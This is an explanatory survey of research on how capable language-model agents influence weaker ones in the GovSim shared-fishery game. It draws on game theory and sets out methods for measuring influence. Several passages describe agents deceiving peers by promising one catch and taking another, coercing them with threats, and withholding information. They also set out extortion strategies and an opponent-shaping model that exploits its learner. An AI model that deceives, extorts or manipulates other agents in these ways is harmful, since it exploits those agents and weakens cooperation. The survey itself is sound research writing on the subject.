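# How strong language models influence weaker ones in cooperative groups, and what that means for safety

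## The shared-resource game and what strong, weak and influence mean

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, with a memory, a role and a set of possible actions. Developers increasingly run these agents in groups that share a codebase, a budget or a research task, and each agent acts partly on what the others write and do. The underlying models can differ considerably in ability, which raises the question of whether a more capable agent improves the less capable ones or benefits at their expense, and whether they can make it worse.

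Much of the research on this question uses small games, including one about fishing. Five fishers share a lake. Four run on a strong model and the fifth on a weaker one. In January, before any discussion, the four catch 10 tons each and the fifth catches 20. A mayor then reads out the catches, and the fishers talk. In February, the fifth fisher may cut its catch to 10 tons. The other four may raise theirs to 20 tons each, or fish less to make up for the damage.

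### The rules of the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this shared-resource game as the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim. The players take from a common stock that regrows only if they leave enough of it.

The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and a run lasts up to twelve months. At the start of each month, every agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons. The environment carries out all five requests at once, and if they add up to more than the fish available, it hands out the fish unit by unit at random until none are left. The catches then become public, and the agents talk freely in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and fishing ends. The instructions give each agent a selfish but patient goal, to earn as much as it can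 over many months at $1,000 a ton, and mention that the agent can use the chat to negotiate and persuade. Piatti and colleagues tried to keep out wording that would nudge the agents towards generosity or greed.

If the stock at the start of a month is h and the group catches x in total, the remaining h − x doubles to 2(h − x). The stock does not shrink if 2(h − x) is at least h, so the largest sustainable catch is h/2, the "sustainability threshold". From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely.

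In the scene above, the five fishers catch 60 tons in January. That leaves 40, which double to 80. If everyone now takes 10 tons a month, the stock goes from 80 to 60 to 20, and the lake is empty in April. If everyone takes 8, the stock stays at 80. If everyone takes 6 for a single month, it is back at 100 in March, so the group can recover from one greedy month with one month of smaller catches. But if one fisher takes 20 tons every month, the other four can keep the lake full only by taking less than an equal share, an average of 7.5 tons each.

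The agents make their first harvest before they talk, so each agent's first catch depends only on the model and its instructions. This gives researchers a baseline from before the agents influence each other, but it also means a group can ruin the lake before anyone can persuade anyone. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the original work and attributed the runs that ended within a month or two mainly to harvesting before talking.

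### Scoring a run

Piatti and colleagues score each run on several measures. The last two columns below give each measure's value for a perfect group and for a group whose members each take 20 tons in the first month.

| Measure | Definition | Perfect group | Lake emptied in month one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Months for which the stock stays above 5 tons | 12 | 1 |
| Survival rate | Share of runs that last all 12 months | 100% | 0% |
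| Total gain | Tons that one agent catches over the whole run | 120 | 20 |
| Efficiency | The group's catch as a share of the 600 tons that 12 sustainable months yield | 100% | 16.7% |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient (a standard index of inequality) of the agents' total gains | 100% | 100% |
| Over-usage | Share of individual catches above the sustainable limit | 0% | 100%, if the limit is 10 tons per fisher |

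For n agents, where Rᵢ is agent i's total gain, equality is 1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n ΣRᵢ), and the sum in the numerator runs over all ordered pairs. Four catches of 10 and one of 20 give 1 − 80/600, or about 87%. A high equality score means little on its own, because five agents that deplete the lake together still score 100% if their catches are equal. A group can also keep the lake alive while catching far less than it could have. Groups of GPT-4o agents kept the lake alive for all twelve months, but each agent caught only 71 tons out of a possible 120.

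Over-usage figures can be compared within a study but not between studies. The written definition sets the limit at the threshold for the whole group, 50 tons at a full lake, so a fisher who takes 20 tons does not count as an over-user. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, reads it that way, and replaced the measure with a group-level one because individual catches above that limit never exceeded 1.08% of harvests with newer models. However, Curvo and colleagues report 100% over-usage for five GPT-4o-mini agents that ended the first month with 20 tons each, which fits a limit of 10 tons per fisher. Piatti and colleagues report 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, whose groups emptied the lake just as fast.

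### What same-model groups did

In the main 2024 experiments, all five agents in a group ran on the same model. Piatti and colleagues count 15 models (their detailed tables list 16) and gave each five runs in three mathematically identical settings. These were the fishery, a pasture where shepherds decide how many flocks to graze, and a river where factory owners decide how much to produce and therefore how much to pollute.

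Only 2 of the 45 combinations of model and setting sustained the resource, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in the fishery. Most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month. GPT-4o had the highest average survival rate across the three settings, just under 54%, with 100% in the fishery, 20% in the pasture and 40% at the river.

These results are now dated. Rehm ran groups of newer models on a modified fishery in which an agent starves unless it has 7 tons a round from its catch or savings. The paper is mainly about agents that write their own laws, but it includes control runs without laws. In those runs, with the lake's capacity steady at 100 tons, GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents alive for twelve rounds in all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Haiku's lakes lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Five runs per model is very few, but it is enough to show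 that a newer model does not necessarily play well.

### Strong and weak

"Strong" can mean at least three things in this literature: a larger or generally more capable model, a model that does better at the game in question, or a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Curvo and colleagues use the second meaning and call a model high-performing if it excels on measures of the game such as survival time. It is most useful to call a model strong or weak only on a stated measure, because a model can easily be strong in one sense and weak in another.

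Even within GovSim, a model can do well in one setting and badly in another. GPT-4-turbo lasted twelve months in every fishery run and two months in every pasture run. Claude 3 Opus averaged 10.2 months in the pasture and 1.0 at the river. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one quantity, fish, while the other settings link two, such as sheep and grass. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In Rehm's control runs, Mistral Large 3 preserved the lake every time, while Mistral Small 4 did so in three runs out of five. But Mistral Large 3's agents fished so little that on average more than three of the five starved, and the whole group never survived. With Mistral Small 4, the whole group survived in three runs.

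Ability is also different from willingness to cooperate, which here means what an agent does when it is able to help, whatever its motives. Piatti and colleagues gave each model short test questions outside the game. Llama-3-70B worked out the sustainable catch correctly every time when told that all fishers catch the same amount. But when asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount in 4% of cases, and in the game its groups emptied the lake in the first month.

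Piatti and colleagues changed that by adding a line to each agent's memory stating that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a given amount. They call this universalization, after the moral test "what if everybody does that?". With the added line, Llama-3-70B lasted all twelve months in the fishery, and survival time rose by four months on average across models and settings. Silverio et al., in *Reproducibility Study*, found that most of the benefit comes from the number in the line and little from the moral principle. This is consistent with a model that can do the calculation when asked but does not do it unprompted. It also means that a collapse in GovSim is weak evidence of greed.

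Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated the two more clearly. Ten agents, all running the same model, hold different pieces of information and need each other's pieces to finish their tasks. Agents lose nothing by sending a piece, and every agent has instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of what perfect play would, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When every request was fulfilled automatically, o3 rose to 95%, so it could do the tasks. When the requests were automated and the agents only had to answer them, o3 stayed at 15% because its agents were withholding information.

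However, o3-mini also fell to 17% in the condition with automatic requests, so the experiment explains o3's poor score better than it explains the gap between the two models. Across all eight models in the study, general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, had almost no correlation with the group's performance (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a modest link, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that a stronger model will work better in a group. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* and *CoopEval* both link stronger reasoning to less cooperation in games that reward selfishness.

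### Why groups mix models

A mixed group is one whose agents run on different models. The most obvious reason to build one is to save money. At April 2024 prices, Piatti and colleagues put one twelve-month run at about $20 on Claude 3 Opus and $0.30 on Claude 3 Haiku. If one or two expensive agents could restrain several cheap ones, the saving would be large. Curvo and colleagues propose this trade-off after a test in which a lone GPT-4o-mini agent cut its catch after talking with four stronger agents.

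Other mixed groups form without planning, as when two people who chose different products have their assistants negotiate a meeting. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses that situation as one of its test environments. In a third arrangement, a large model plans the work and assigns pieces to smaller ones, so the more capable model also has more authority.

Experimenters often avoid mixed groups. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies how relationships between agents affect cooperation in GovSim, uses a single model within each team because gaps in ability might by themselves produce leadership, deference or exploitation. This design suits the study's purpose, and it also helps explain why so many GovSim results concern groups of equally capable agents.

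### Influence

One agent influences another when its words or actions change the other's behaviour. Smith and colleagues study a narrower kind of influence, deliberate steering towards an outcome, and classify it by how it works on the target's decision.

Persuasion works through information, arguments or framing that the target takes into its own reasoning. For example, a fisher might point out that taking 20 tons each would empty the lake, and propose a limit of 10. Deception works through false information. GovSim's public catch reports make it hard to deceive others about last month's catch, but an agent can still promise to take 10 tons and then take 20. Experimenters can also switch the reports off to see what happens. Coercion works through harm that an agent threatens and imposes. The basic game has no fines, so a fisher's only real threat is to overfish too, for example by taking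 20 tons if another fisher does so again. Smith and colleagues note that the three often occur together, for instance when a threat comes with a justification that makes it easier to give in.

When Piatti and colleagues removed the chat for the four models that had done best in GovSim, over-usage rose by about 22 percentage points. But GPT-4o's fishery still survived for twelve months in every run without chat, so chat was not necessary for its survival.

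Another experiment tested how a group influences a newcomer with different aims. Four agents fished together for three months, then a fifth joined, instructed to make money and not care whether any fish remained. It began with a large catch but reduced it after discussions with the others. The fishery survived in all five runs, although the average gain fell from 109 tons to 81. The pasture and the river did worse, surviving an average of 4.4 and 3.4 months, against 6.6 and 9.2 without a newcomer. All five agents in the fishery ran on the same model, so that experiment tested the effect of a difference in goals rather than in ability.

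Agents can also influence each other without meaning to. Smith and colleagues mention this possibility but set it aside. An agent that sees four catches of 10 in the mayor's report may take 10 next month because that seems to be what fishers here do. It could just as well follow the example of a fisher who took 20 and lost nothing by it. This kind of influence requires no argument, and weak agents can influence strong ones this way as easily as the reverse.

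Agents can also influence each other through the stock of fish. After the weaker fisher's 20-ton catch in January, the lake holds 80 tons in February, and an agent that does the arithmetic will take 8 tons instead of 10. The weaker fisher has then changed the stronger ones' behaviour without any discussion, but a researcher who looked only at the catches could easily mistake the change for an effect of discussion.

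## What game theory says one capable player can do to others

Economists and game theorists studied how one player can influence others long before researchers tested language models in cooperative games. A player can set an example that others copy, commit to a rule that ties the other side's earnings to its own, or steer what the others learn over many games. Each method works only under certain conditions, and none requires the influential player to be more capable in general.

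### Leading by example

Economists usually use the public goods game to study how one player's example affects others. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports an experiment in which 44 students in Zurich played a typical version. Each member of a group of four receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a player who contributes g tokens earns 20 − g + 0.4G, where G is the group's total. A contributed token is therefore worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who contributed it. If nobody contributes, each earns 20. If all four contribute everything, each earns 32, but any one of them would earn more by contributing less.

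The students filled in a table stating how much they would contribute if the others gave 0 tokens on average, 1 token, and so on up to 20. They played only once, so nobody could gain from building a reputation. Half of them (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 13 were free riders, who gave nothing in every case, and six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Even the conditional cooperators leaned in their own favour, and only 12% of their entries were higher than what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues think contributions nearly always decline when a group plays repeatedly because the free riders pull the average down and the conditional cooperators respond with slightly less than that average.

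A simple model shows how much one steady player can change this. Suppose each conditional cooperator gives 90% of what the other three gave on average in the previous round. Four such players drift towards zero. If one of the four instead gives all 20 tokens every round, the other three settle at 15 each. The steady player then earns 26, which is less than the others' 31 but more than the 20 that everyone gets when cooperation fails. But if one of the three followers is a free rider, the remaining two settle at about 8.6 tokens, and the steady player earns only 14.9, less than it would have earned by giving nothing. The steady player also has less influence in larger groups. With nine followers instead of three, and no free riders, each follower settles at 10 tokens. A player who steadily gives nothing pulls conditional cooperators down in the same way, which is one reason to look at the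 groups in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, which combined the reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o.

Experiments with human leaders broadly fit this picture. In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2006), people played in groups of four. In groups with a leader, one member contributed first, and the others saw the amount before choosing their own. Over 16 rounds, groups without a leader contributed 40.2% of their tokens and groups with a fixed leader 52.4%. The leaders gave 61% and their followers 50%. These figures appear in *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023), a meta-analysis that pools the raw data from 14 such experiments. In the 11 experiments that included groups without a leader, having one raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points.

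Leaders gave more than their followers on average and so earned less, which economists call the leader's curse. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that followers give about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the leader. With the Zurich payoffs, an extra token costs the leader 0.6 tokens after its own return, but the leader gains 0.84 if three followers respond at that rate. Even a selfish leader would come out slightly ahead, while each follower would gain more than twice as much. However, leaders also react to their followers, so part of the 0.7 probably comes from followers influencing leaders.

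Leaders do not always raise contributions, and in three of the pooled experiments, groups with a leader contributed somewhat less than groups without one. One of the three appears in Rivas and Sutter's *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments* (2008), where contributions depended heavily on whether the leader volunteered. When any member could volunteer to go first, contributions averaged 15.7 tokens out of 25. When the experimenters imposed the same sequence of leaders on other groups, the average was 8.7, below the 10.0 of groups with no leader. A leader who contributed last, after seeing everyone else's choice, made little difference (10.9). The highest average, 20.8, came from groups in Güth and colleagues' experiment whose leader could exclude a member for a round, a formal power that goes well beyond setting an example.

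A leader's first move seems to matter most. In *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Gächter and Renner (2014) asked players in each of ten rounds what they expected others to give. In the first round, the leader's contribution strongly influenced what followers expected and gave. Later, followers paid more attention to other followers' past contributions than to the leader's current one. A leader who started low therefore found it hard to raise followers' contributions by giving more later.

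In the pooled experiment closest to a fishery, by Moxnes and van der Heijden, players could put money into something that harmed the whole group or into a harmless alternative. Leaders put 85% of their money into the harmless alternative. Their followers put in 25%, compared with 14% in groups without a leader. The leaders' restraint had an effect, but followers still put most of their money into the harmful option.

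### Fixing the terms of a repeated game

Setting an example only works on players who want to match it. William Press and Freeman Dyson found in 2012 that a player can also gain a kind of control that does not depend on the other player's attitudes. They studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

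Press and Dyson proved that one player can force a linear relation between the two average scores, whatever strategy the other uses. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, set out the general theory, whose name comes from a step in the original proof. The most notorious case is extortion. If X is the extortioner's average score and Y the other player's, the extortioner enforces

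X − 1 = χ(Y − 1)

where 1 is the payoff when both defect and χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always three times the other player's gain.

The extortioner needs to remember only the last round. Let c be 1 if it has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected, let x and y be the two players' scores in that round, and let p be its chance of cooperating next. It sets

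p − c = [(x − 1) − 3(y − 1)] / 26

Any divisor of at least 13 keeps the chances between 0 and 1. Over a long game, the average of p and the average of c must be equal, because both measure how often the extortioner cooperates. The left side then averages to zero, so the right side does too, which gives X − 1 = 3(Y − 1) whatever strategy the other player uses.

Hilbe and colleagues credit the generous counterpart to Stewart and Plotkin. A generous player instead measures both payoffs against the payoff for mutual cooperation, and enforces 3 − X = 3(3 − Y). If cooperation falls short, its loss is three times the other player's. The table uses the same divisor for both strategies.

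| | Extortionate player, factor 3 | Generous player, factor 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cooperating after both cooperated | 11/13 | 1 |
| After it cooperated and the other defected | 1/2 | 17/26 |
| After it defected and the other cooperated | 7/26 | 11/26 |
| After both defected | 0 | 2/13 |
| Average scores if the other always cooperates | 3.73 for itself, 1.91 for the other | 3 each |
| Average scores if the other always defects | 1 each | 0.69 for itself, 2.23 for the other |

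Against an extortioner, the other player does best by cooperating in every round. That player then scores an average of 21/11 per round, or about 1.91, while the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages 41/11, or about 3.73. An opponent that learns to maximize its own score will end up cooperating in every round, although both players could have had a stable 3 each. Full cooperation is also the best reply to the generous player, but it then gives both players 3.

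The extortioner is vulnerable because it controls how the two scores relate but not how high they are. If the other player refuses its terms by always defecting, both get 1. Refusing lowers the other player's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. A player's willingness to refuse depends on how much it dislikes being behind. Eisenkopf and Kölpin use a standard model in which a player subtracts some fraction of the gap to a better-off partner from its own payoff. The gap here is 1.82, so a player who subtracts more than half of it would rather have 1 each than accept the extortioner's terms. Two extortioners who meet also end up with 1 each, since they can't both earn three times the other's gain.

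A strategy can also beat its opponent without scoring well. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran thousands of computer tournaments with 195 strategies and found that none did well across different kinds of tournament (*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, 2024).

In larger groups, Hilbe and colleagues show, one player can still enforce a relation between its own score and the average score of the others, but the range shrinks. In a public goods game with n players, in which the group multiplies contributions by r and shares them equally, the largest extortion factor available to one player is

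χ = (n − 1)r / ((n − 1)r − n)

once the group is large enough for a limit to exist. With r = 1.6, as in the Zurich game, the maximum is 6 for four players, about 4.6 for five and 3.3 for ten, and it approaches 2.7 in very large groups. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game*, likewise found that one player can dictate the others' total payoff only if the group or the multiplier is small.

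Players can recover this power by forming an alliance. If at least (r − 1)/r of the group follows the same strategy, Hilbe and colleagues find no upper limit to the extortion factor. For r = 1.6, the threshold is 37.5%, or at least four players in a group of ten. This could matter for language-model agents because several copies of one model might follow the same policy without negotiating it. Even then, the alliance controls only the outsiders' average score. An outsider who free-rides still earns more than outsiders who cooperate, so the strategy is poorly suited to disciplining a particular member.

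The basic theorem also assumes an endless game. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) extends it to games with a finite expected length. *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* (2021) adds a minimum number of cooperators, which brings the game closer to sharing a resource that can collapse. With this threshold, a single player can no longer set the others' average payoff. Generous strategies are still possible, but the threshold moves them towards an even split.

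### Steering how another player learns

An extortioner follows a fixed rule and leaves the other player to find the best reply. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs improve by trial and reward, have gone further by building players that anticipate how the other will learn, which they call opponent shaping.

Two ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma each treat the other as a fixed part of the environment, and they reliably end up defecting. A 2018 method called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) changes what one of them tries to maximise. Player 1's expected score is V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two players' strategies. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise that score with θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA player tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change player 2 is about to make in response. It can therefore accept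 a worse result now if that teaches player 2 something useful. Two LOLA players can learn tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move.

LOLA requires a model of the other player's learning rule and looks only one update ahead. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping, 2022) avoids both problems by treating a whole series of games as one larger game. The other player learns between games, and M-FOS tries to maximise its own total reward over the series. It learns from experience which behaviour leads to more reward later, so it doesn't need a model of how the other player learns.

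*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts this idea to language models. Both players run on the same small open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and each gives its move as a single token. They play in series of five 20-round games. The ordinary learner sees the last round and updates its weights after every game. The shaper also sees a running count of past outcomes and updates only after the whole series, so its training rewards it for changes it causes in the learner.

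| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (one side's gain is the other's loss) | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken (the worst result is that neither gives way) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt (the best result needs both to cooperate) | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

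The scores are averages per round after training, over five training runs with a shaper. The prisoner's dilemma scores suggest a top payoff of about 4, so they are not directly comparable with the 3.73 above. An extortioner's victim still earns more than it would from mutual defection, but the learner here averaged 0.10, far below that level, and kept cooperating. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a time to keep the learner cooperative, and then gradually stopped cooperating. Learners that started more cooperative ended up slightly worse off, possibly because a learner that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting and so gathers little evidence that defecting would earn it more.

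To test whether the extra information alone explained the advantage, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one player a summary of past moves but trained it as an ordinary learner. The summary was not enough, so the advantage depends on training over the longer horizon.

Shaping can also help both sides, as it did in the last two games. In the stag hunt, 90% of the runs with ordinary learners settled on the worse of two stable outcomes, while the shaper led every run to the better one. The modified prisoner's dilemma also ended in mutual cooperation, but only because the shaper had a private reason to want it. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' scores. In the resulting equilibrium, the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects, so a purely benevolent shaper can be exploited.

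This is good evidence that one language model can shape another, but it does not show that stronger models shape weaker ones, because both players used the same model. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether smaller models are easier to shape or larger ones are better at shaping. The players also could not talk to each other, and the learner's weights changed between games. Most agents in the shared-resource experiments have fixed weights and adapt only through what is in their memory or chat, which may make them harder to steer or just change how they can be steered.

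### A strong agent among weak ones at the lake

Suppose one strong agent shares GovSim's 100-ton lake with four weak ones. It can lead by example only if some fish are left after January, because no agent has seen another's catch before then. If the weak agents take 20 tons each and the strong one takes nothing, 20 tons remain and double to 40 for February. If the strong agent takes 10, February starts with 20. If the weak agents take 25 each, the lake is empty whatever the strong one does. Most of the smaller models that Piatti and colleagues tested used up the resource in the first month, so an example would have come too late for them.

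If the game lasts more than one month, the theory predicts that the strong agent's low catch will lead the others to lower theirs, provided that they respond to what they see. About half of the Zurich students did, but there is no reason to expect the same share among language models. An agent that names the same number every month will not follow anyone. If a mixed group has too many such agents, the strong one is in the same position as the steady contributor grouped with a free rider, who would have done better to stop contributing.

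An extortionate strong agent would take 20 tons every month and threaten to overfish if the others did not limit their catches. If they give in and take 7.5 tons each, the lake stays full, and over twelve months the strong agent gets 240 tons and each of the others 90. If they refuse and everyone takes 20 in January, the lake is empty and each has 20 tons. Giving in is better for a patient agent, but the agent has to work that out, and many weak models in GovSim did not look that far ahead. Extortion should therefore work better on moderately capable agents than on very weak ones. The threat is also less credible than in the prisoner's dilemma, because carrying it out can destroy the stock on which the extortioner's own future catches depend. In the prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner can punish a defection and return to the same game in the next round.

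Opponent shaping requires other agents that adapt in ways the strong agent can anticipate, and enough time for the strong agent to profit from the change. Twelve months with one group is short compared with the hundreds of training rounds that Garcia Segura and colleagues used. A strong agent would be much better able to shape weak agents if it met the same ones in many runs and they carried lessons from one run to the next.

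A weak agent can also gain as much as an extortioner without making a threat or having a plan. Suppose four strong agents share a lake with one weak agent that always takes 20 tons of fish a month. If the strong agents cut back to keep the lake full, the weak agent ends the year with as much as the extortioner did. This depends on the strong agents' ability to calculate and adapt. If they were as inflexible as the weak agent, the fish would run out and it would lose its advantage.

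## How one agent's influence on another is measured

A strong agent that fishes less can keep a lake from running out of fish without changing how its neighbours behave. Suppose five weak agents each take 12 tons a month. Starting from a full lake, they leave 40 tons in January and 20 in February, and the lake is empty in March. If one of them is swapped for a strong agent that takes 2 tons, the group's catch falls to 50 tons a month, exactly what a full lake can replace. The fishery's survival time rises from three months to the full twelve, although the other four agents still take 12 tons each.

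### Own conduct and influence

For catches, which simply add up, a researcher can split the difference between two groups into two parts:

change in the group's catch = (newcomer's catch − catch of the agent it replaced) + change in the other agents' catches

The part in brackets is the newcomer's own behavior, so only the change in the other agents' catches can reflect its influence. In the invented figures below, every group starts February with 80 tons in the lake.

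| Group | Newcomer, or the agent it replaces | Each of the other four | Group's catch | Stock in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weak agents | 12 | 12 | 60 | 40 |
| Newcomer changes nobody | 4 | 12 | 52 | 56 |
| Newcomer restrains the others | 4 | 10 | 44 | 72 |
| Others take advantage of the newcomer | 4 | 13 | 56 | 48 |

All three groups with a newcomer do better than the group of five weak agents. When the newcomer restrains the others, the group takes 16 tons less, 8 because the newcomer takes less and 8 because of its influence on the others. When the others take advantage of the newcomer, the group still takes 4 tons less, but the newcomer's influence is harmful because the others take 4 of the 8 extra tons it leaves in the water.

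The example gives both groups the same February stock because, in an ordinary run, a restrained newcomer also influences the others by leaving more fish in the lake. A researcher can separate that influence from the effect of what the others see the newcomer do or say only by keeping the stock equal.

### Comparing a model with itself

The simplest design compares a model's behaviour in a group of its own copies with its behaviour in a mixed group. Curvo and colleagues did this and counted any departure from a model's usual behaviour as a sign of influence. A departure shows influence only if the researcher knows how the model usually behaves in the same situation. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini empty the lake in January, so there is no record of what the model does in February when grouped with its copies. When a lone GPT-4o-mini agent cuts its catch in a mixed group, its stronger partners'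 arguments may have persuaded it, but it might also have cut back after any discussion, or on seeing that the stock had shrunk.

A better baseline would start five GPT-4o-mini agents in February with 80 tons of fish, show them the January catches from the mixed group, and let them talk to each other. If they also cut their catches to 10 tons each, the stronger partners' influence would explain little of the drop in the mixed group.

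Curvo and colleagues also varied the mix, from four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini to the reverse. If stronger partners influence a weak agent, its behaviour should change as their number grows. But the mix also affects how many fish are left. If strong agents take 10 tons in January and weak ones take 20, the February stock is 80 tons with one weak agent, 60 with two, 40 with three and 20 with four. A weak agent with few strong partners therefore has both fewer partners urging restraint and fewer fish left to conserve. Varying the mix is a good way to find out which groups survive, but this overlap makes it hard to tell why.

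Records of agents that interact freely are even harder to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that language-model agents on a social network wrote posts that drifted away from the backstories in their prompts. This is consistent with influence from other agents, but connected agents may also resemble each other because they were alike to begin with. A map of who replies to whom doesn't establish influence either, because an agent can be at the centre of a conversation without changing what anybody does.

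### Scripted partners

Replacing the partner with a fixed message gives researchers much tighter control. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) inserts an estimate into the chat as if the agent had already given it, then shows the agent a message with another participant's estimate. The message has four versions (neutral, confident, hesitant and long-winded), all with the same number. In a control condition, the agent gets no message and is only asked to reconsider.

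A control with no peer message matters because models change their answers when asked to think again. Suppose an agent starts at 40%, hears a peer say 60%, and moves to 48%. If it moves to 45% when asked to reconsider without the peer's message, the peer accounts for only 3 of the 8 points. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) shows the effect of a control in an experiment where agents doing audit work gave an estimate and then received a scripted challenge. An unsupported challenge from a peer moved at least some estimates in eleven of twelve model settings, but it shifted the average estimate relative to a neutral message in only seven.

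Scripts measure how easily an agent gives way to a given message, but they can't measure how well a strong model finds a message that works, because a script doesn't adapt to the reply. One compromise is to record a real conversation and change a single message in it. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) calls this a message rerun. The rerun keeps the task and the earlier conversation fixed and compares the probabilities the receiving agent gives to each possible answer.

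A message's later effects may matter more than its effect on the next answer. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in a repeated game, a changed action also changes the history behind every later decision. A message that lowers one February catch by 2 tons could lead to an agreement that lasts all year, or the other agents could cancel out the reduction in March. To find out which happens, the researcher has to replay the rest of the game from the changed message. C3, a method covered in the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), does something similar. It fixes the history, samples alternative messages for one agent, and compares how well the group completes its goal after each.

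### The causal-influence measure

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the same idea into a single number. They worked with small neural networks that learn games by trial and reward, and gave some of them extra reward for influencing others. The influence of agent k on agent j is

D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ]

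Here s is the situation that j sees, and p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) gives the probability of each action by j after k's actual action. The comparison distribution, p(aⱼ | s), averages j's response over everything k might have done, weighted by how likely k was to do it:

p(aⱼ | s) = Σ p(aⱼ | ã, s) p(ã | s), summed over k's possible actions ã

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all actions for two distributions P and Q. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If k has several neighbours, the measure adds up k's influence on each of them.

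Suppose a strong fisher either proposes a 10-ton limit or stays silent, each half the time. After a proposal, a weak fisher takes 10 tons with probability 0.8 and 20 tons with probability 0.2. After silence, the probabilities are reversed. On average, then, the weak fisher takes 10 tons half the time, and the influence of a proposal is

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

If the strong fisher instead makes the proposal 90% of the time and the weak fisher responds as before, the weak fisher's average probability of taking 10 tons rises to 0.74, and the influence of a proposal falls to 0.014 bits. The influence of silence is now 0.92 bits because silence is rare. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.10 bits, down from 0.28. This average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's.

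The divergence weights the alternatives by the influencer's own habits, which is a serious drawback for comparing strong and weak models. A strong model that argues for restraint at every meeting would score close to zero, however well its arguments work, because it never does anything else. The plain difference between the weak fisher's two responses is 60 percentage points in both cases. A researcher can avoid the problem by giving the alternatives equal weight when calculating the divergence.

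The measure also doesn't distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. If the proposal made the weak fisher take 20 tons with probability 0.8 and silence made it take 10, the score would still be 0.28 bits. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions need not be cooperative, but they argue that influence through messages is safer, because a listener trained only on its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. In their experiments, agents that were more often influenced by messages tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. The argument is weaker for language-model agents with fixed weights, because they haven't been trained in this way to ignore unhelpful messages.

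In one game, agents collected apples without exchanging messages. An agent trained with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple. When it set off towards an apple that a second agent could not see, the second agent could infer that an apple was there and changed its planned actions.

To apply the measure, a researcher must know how the target would have responded if the other agent had acted differently while the target's situation and memory stayed the same. This is fairly easy to find out with language models. In GovSim, the researcher could save a weak agent's memory after the January chat, then ask for its February catch a hundred times with the strong agent's proposal and a hundred times without it.

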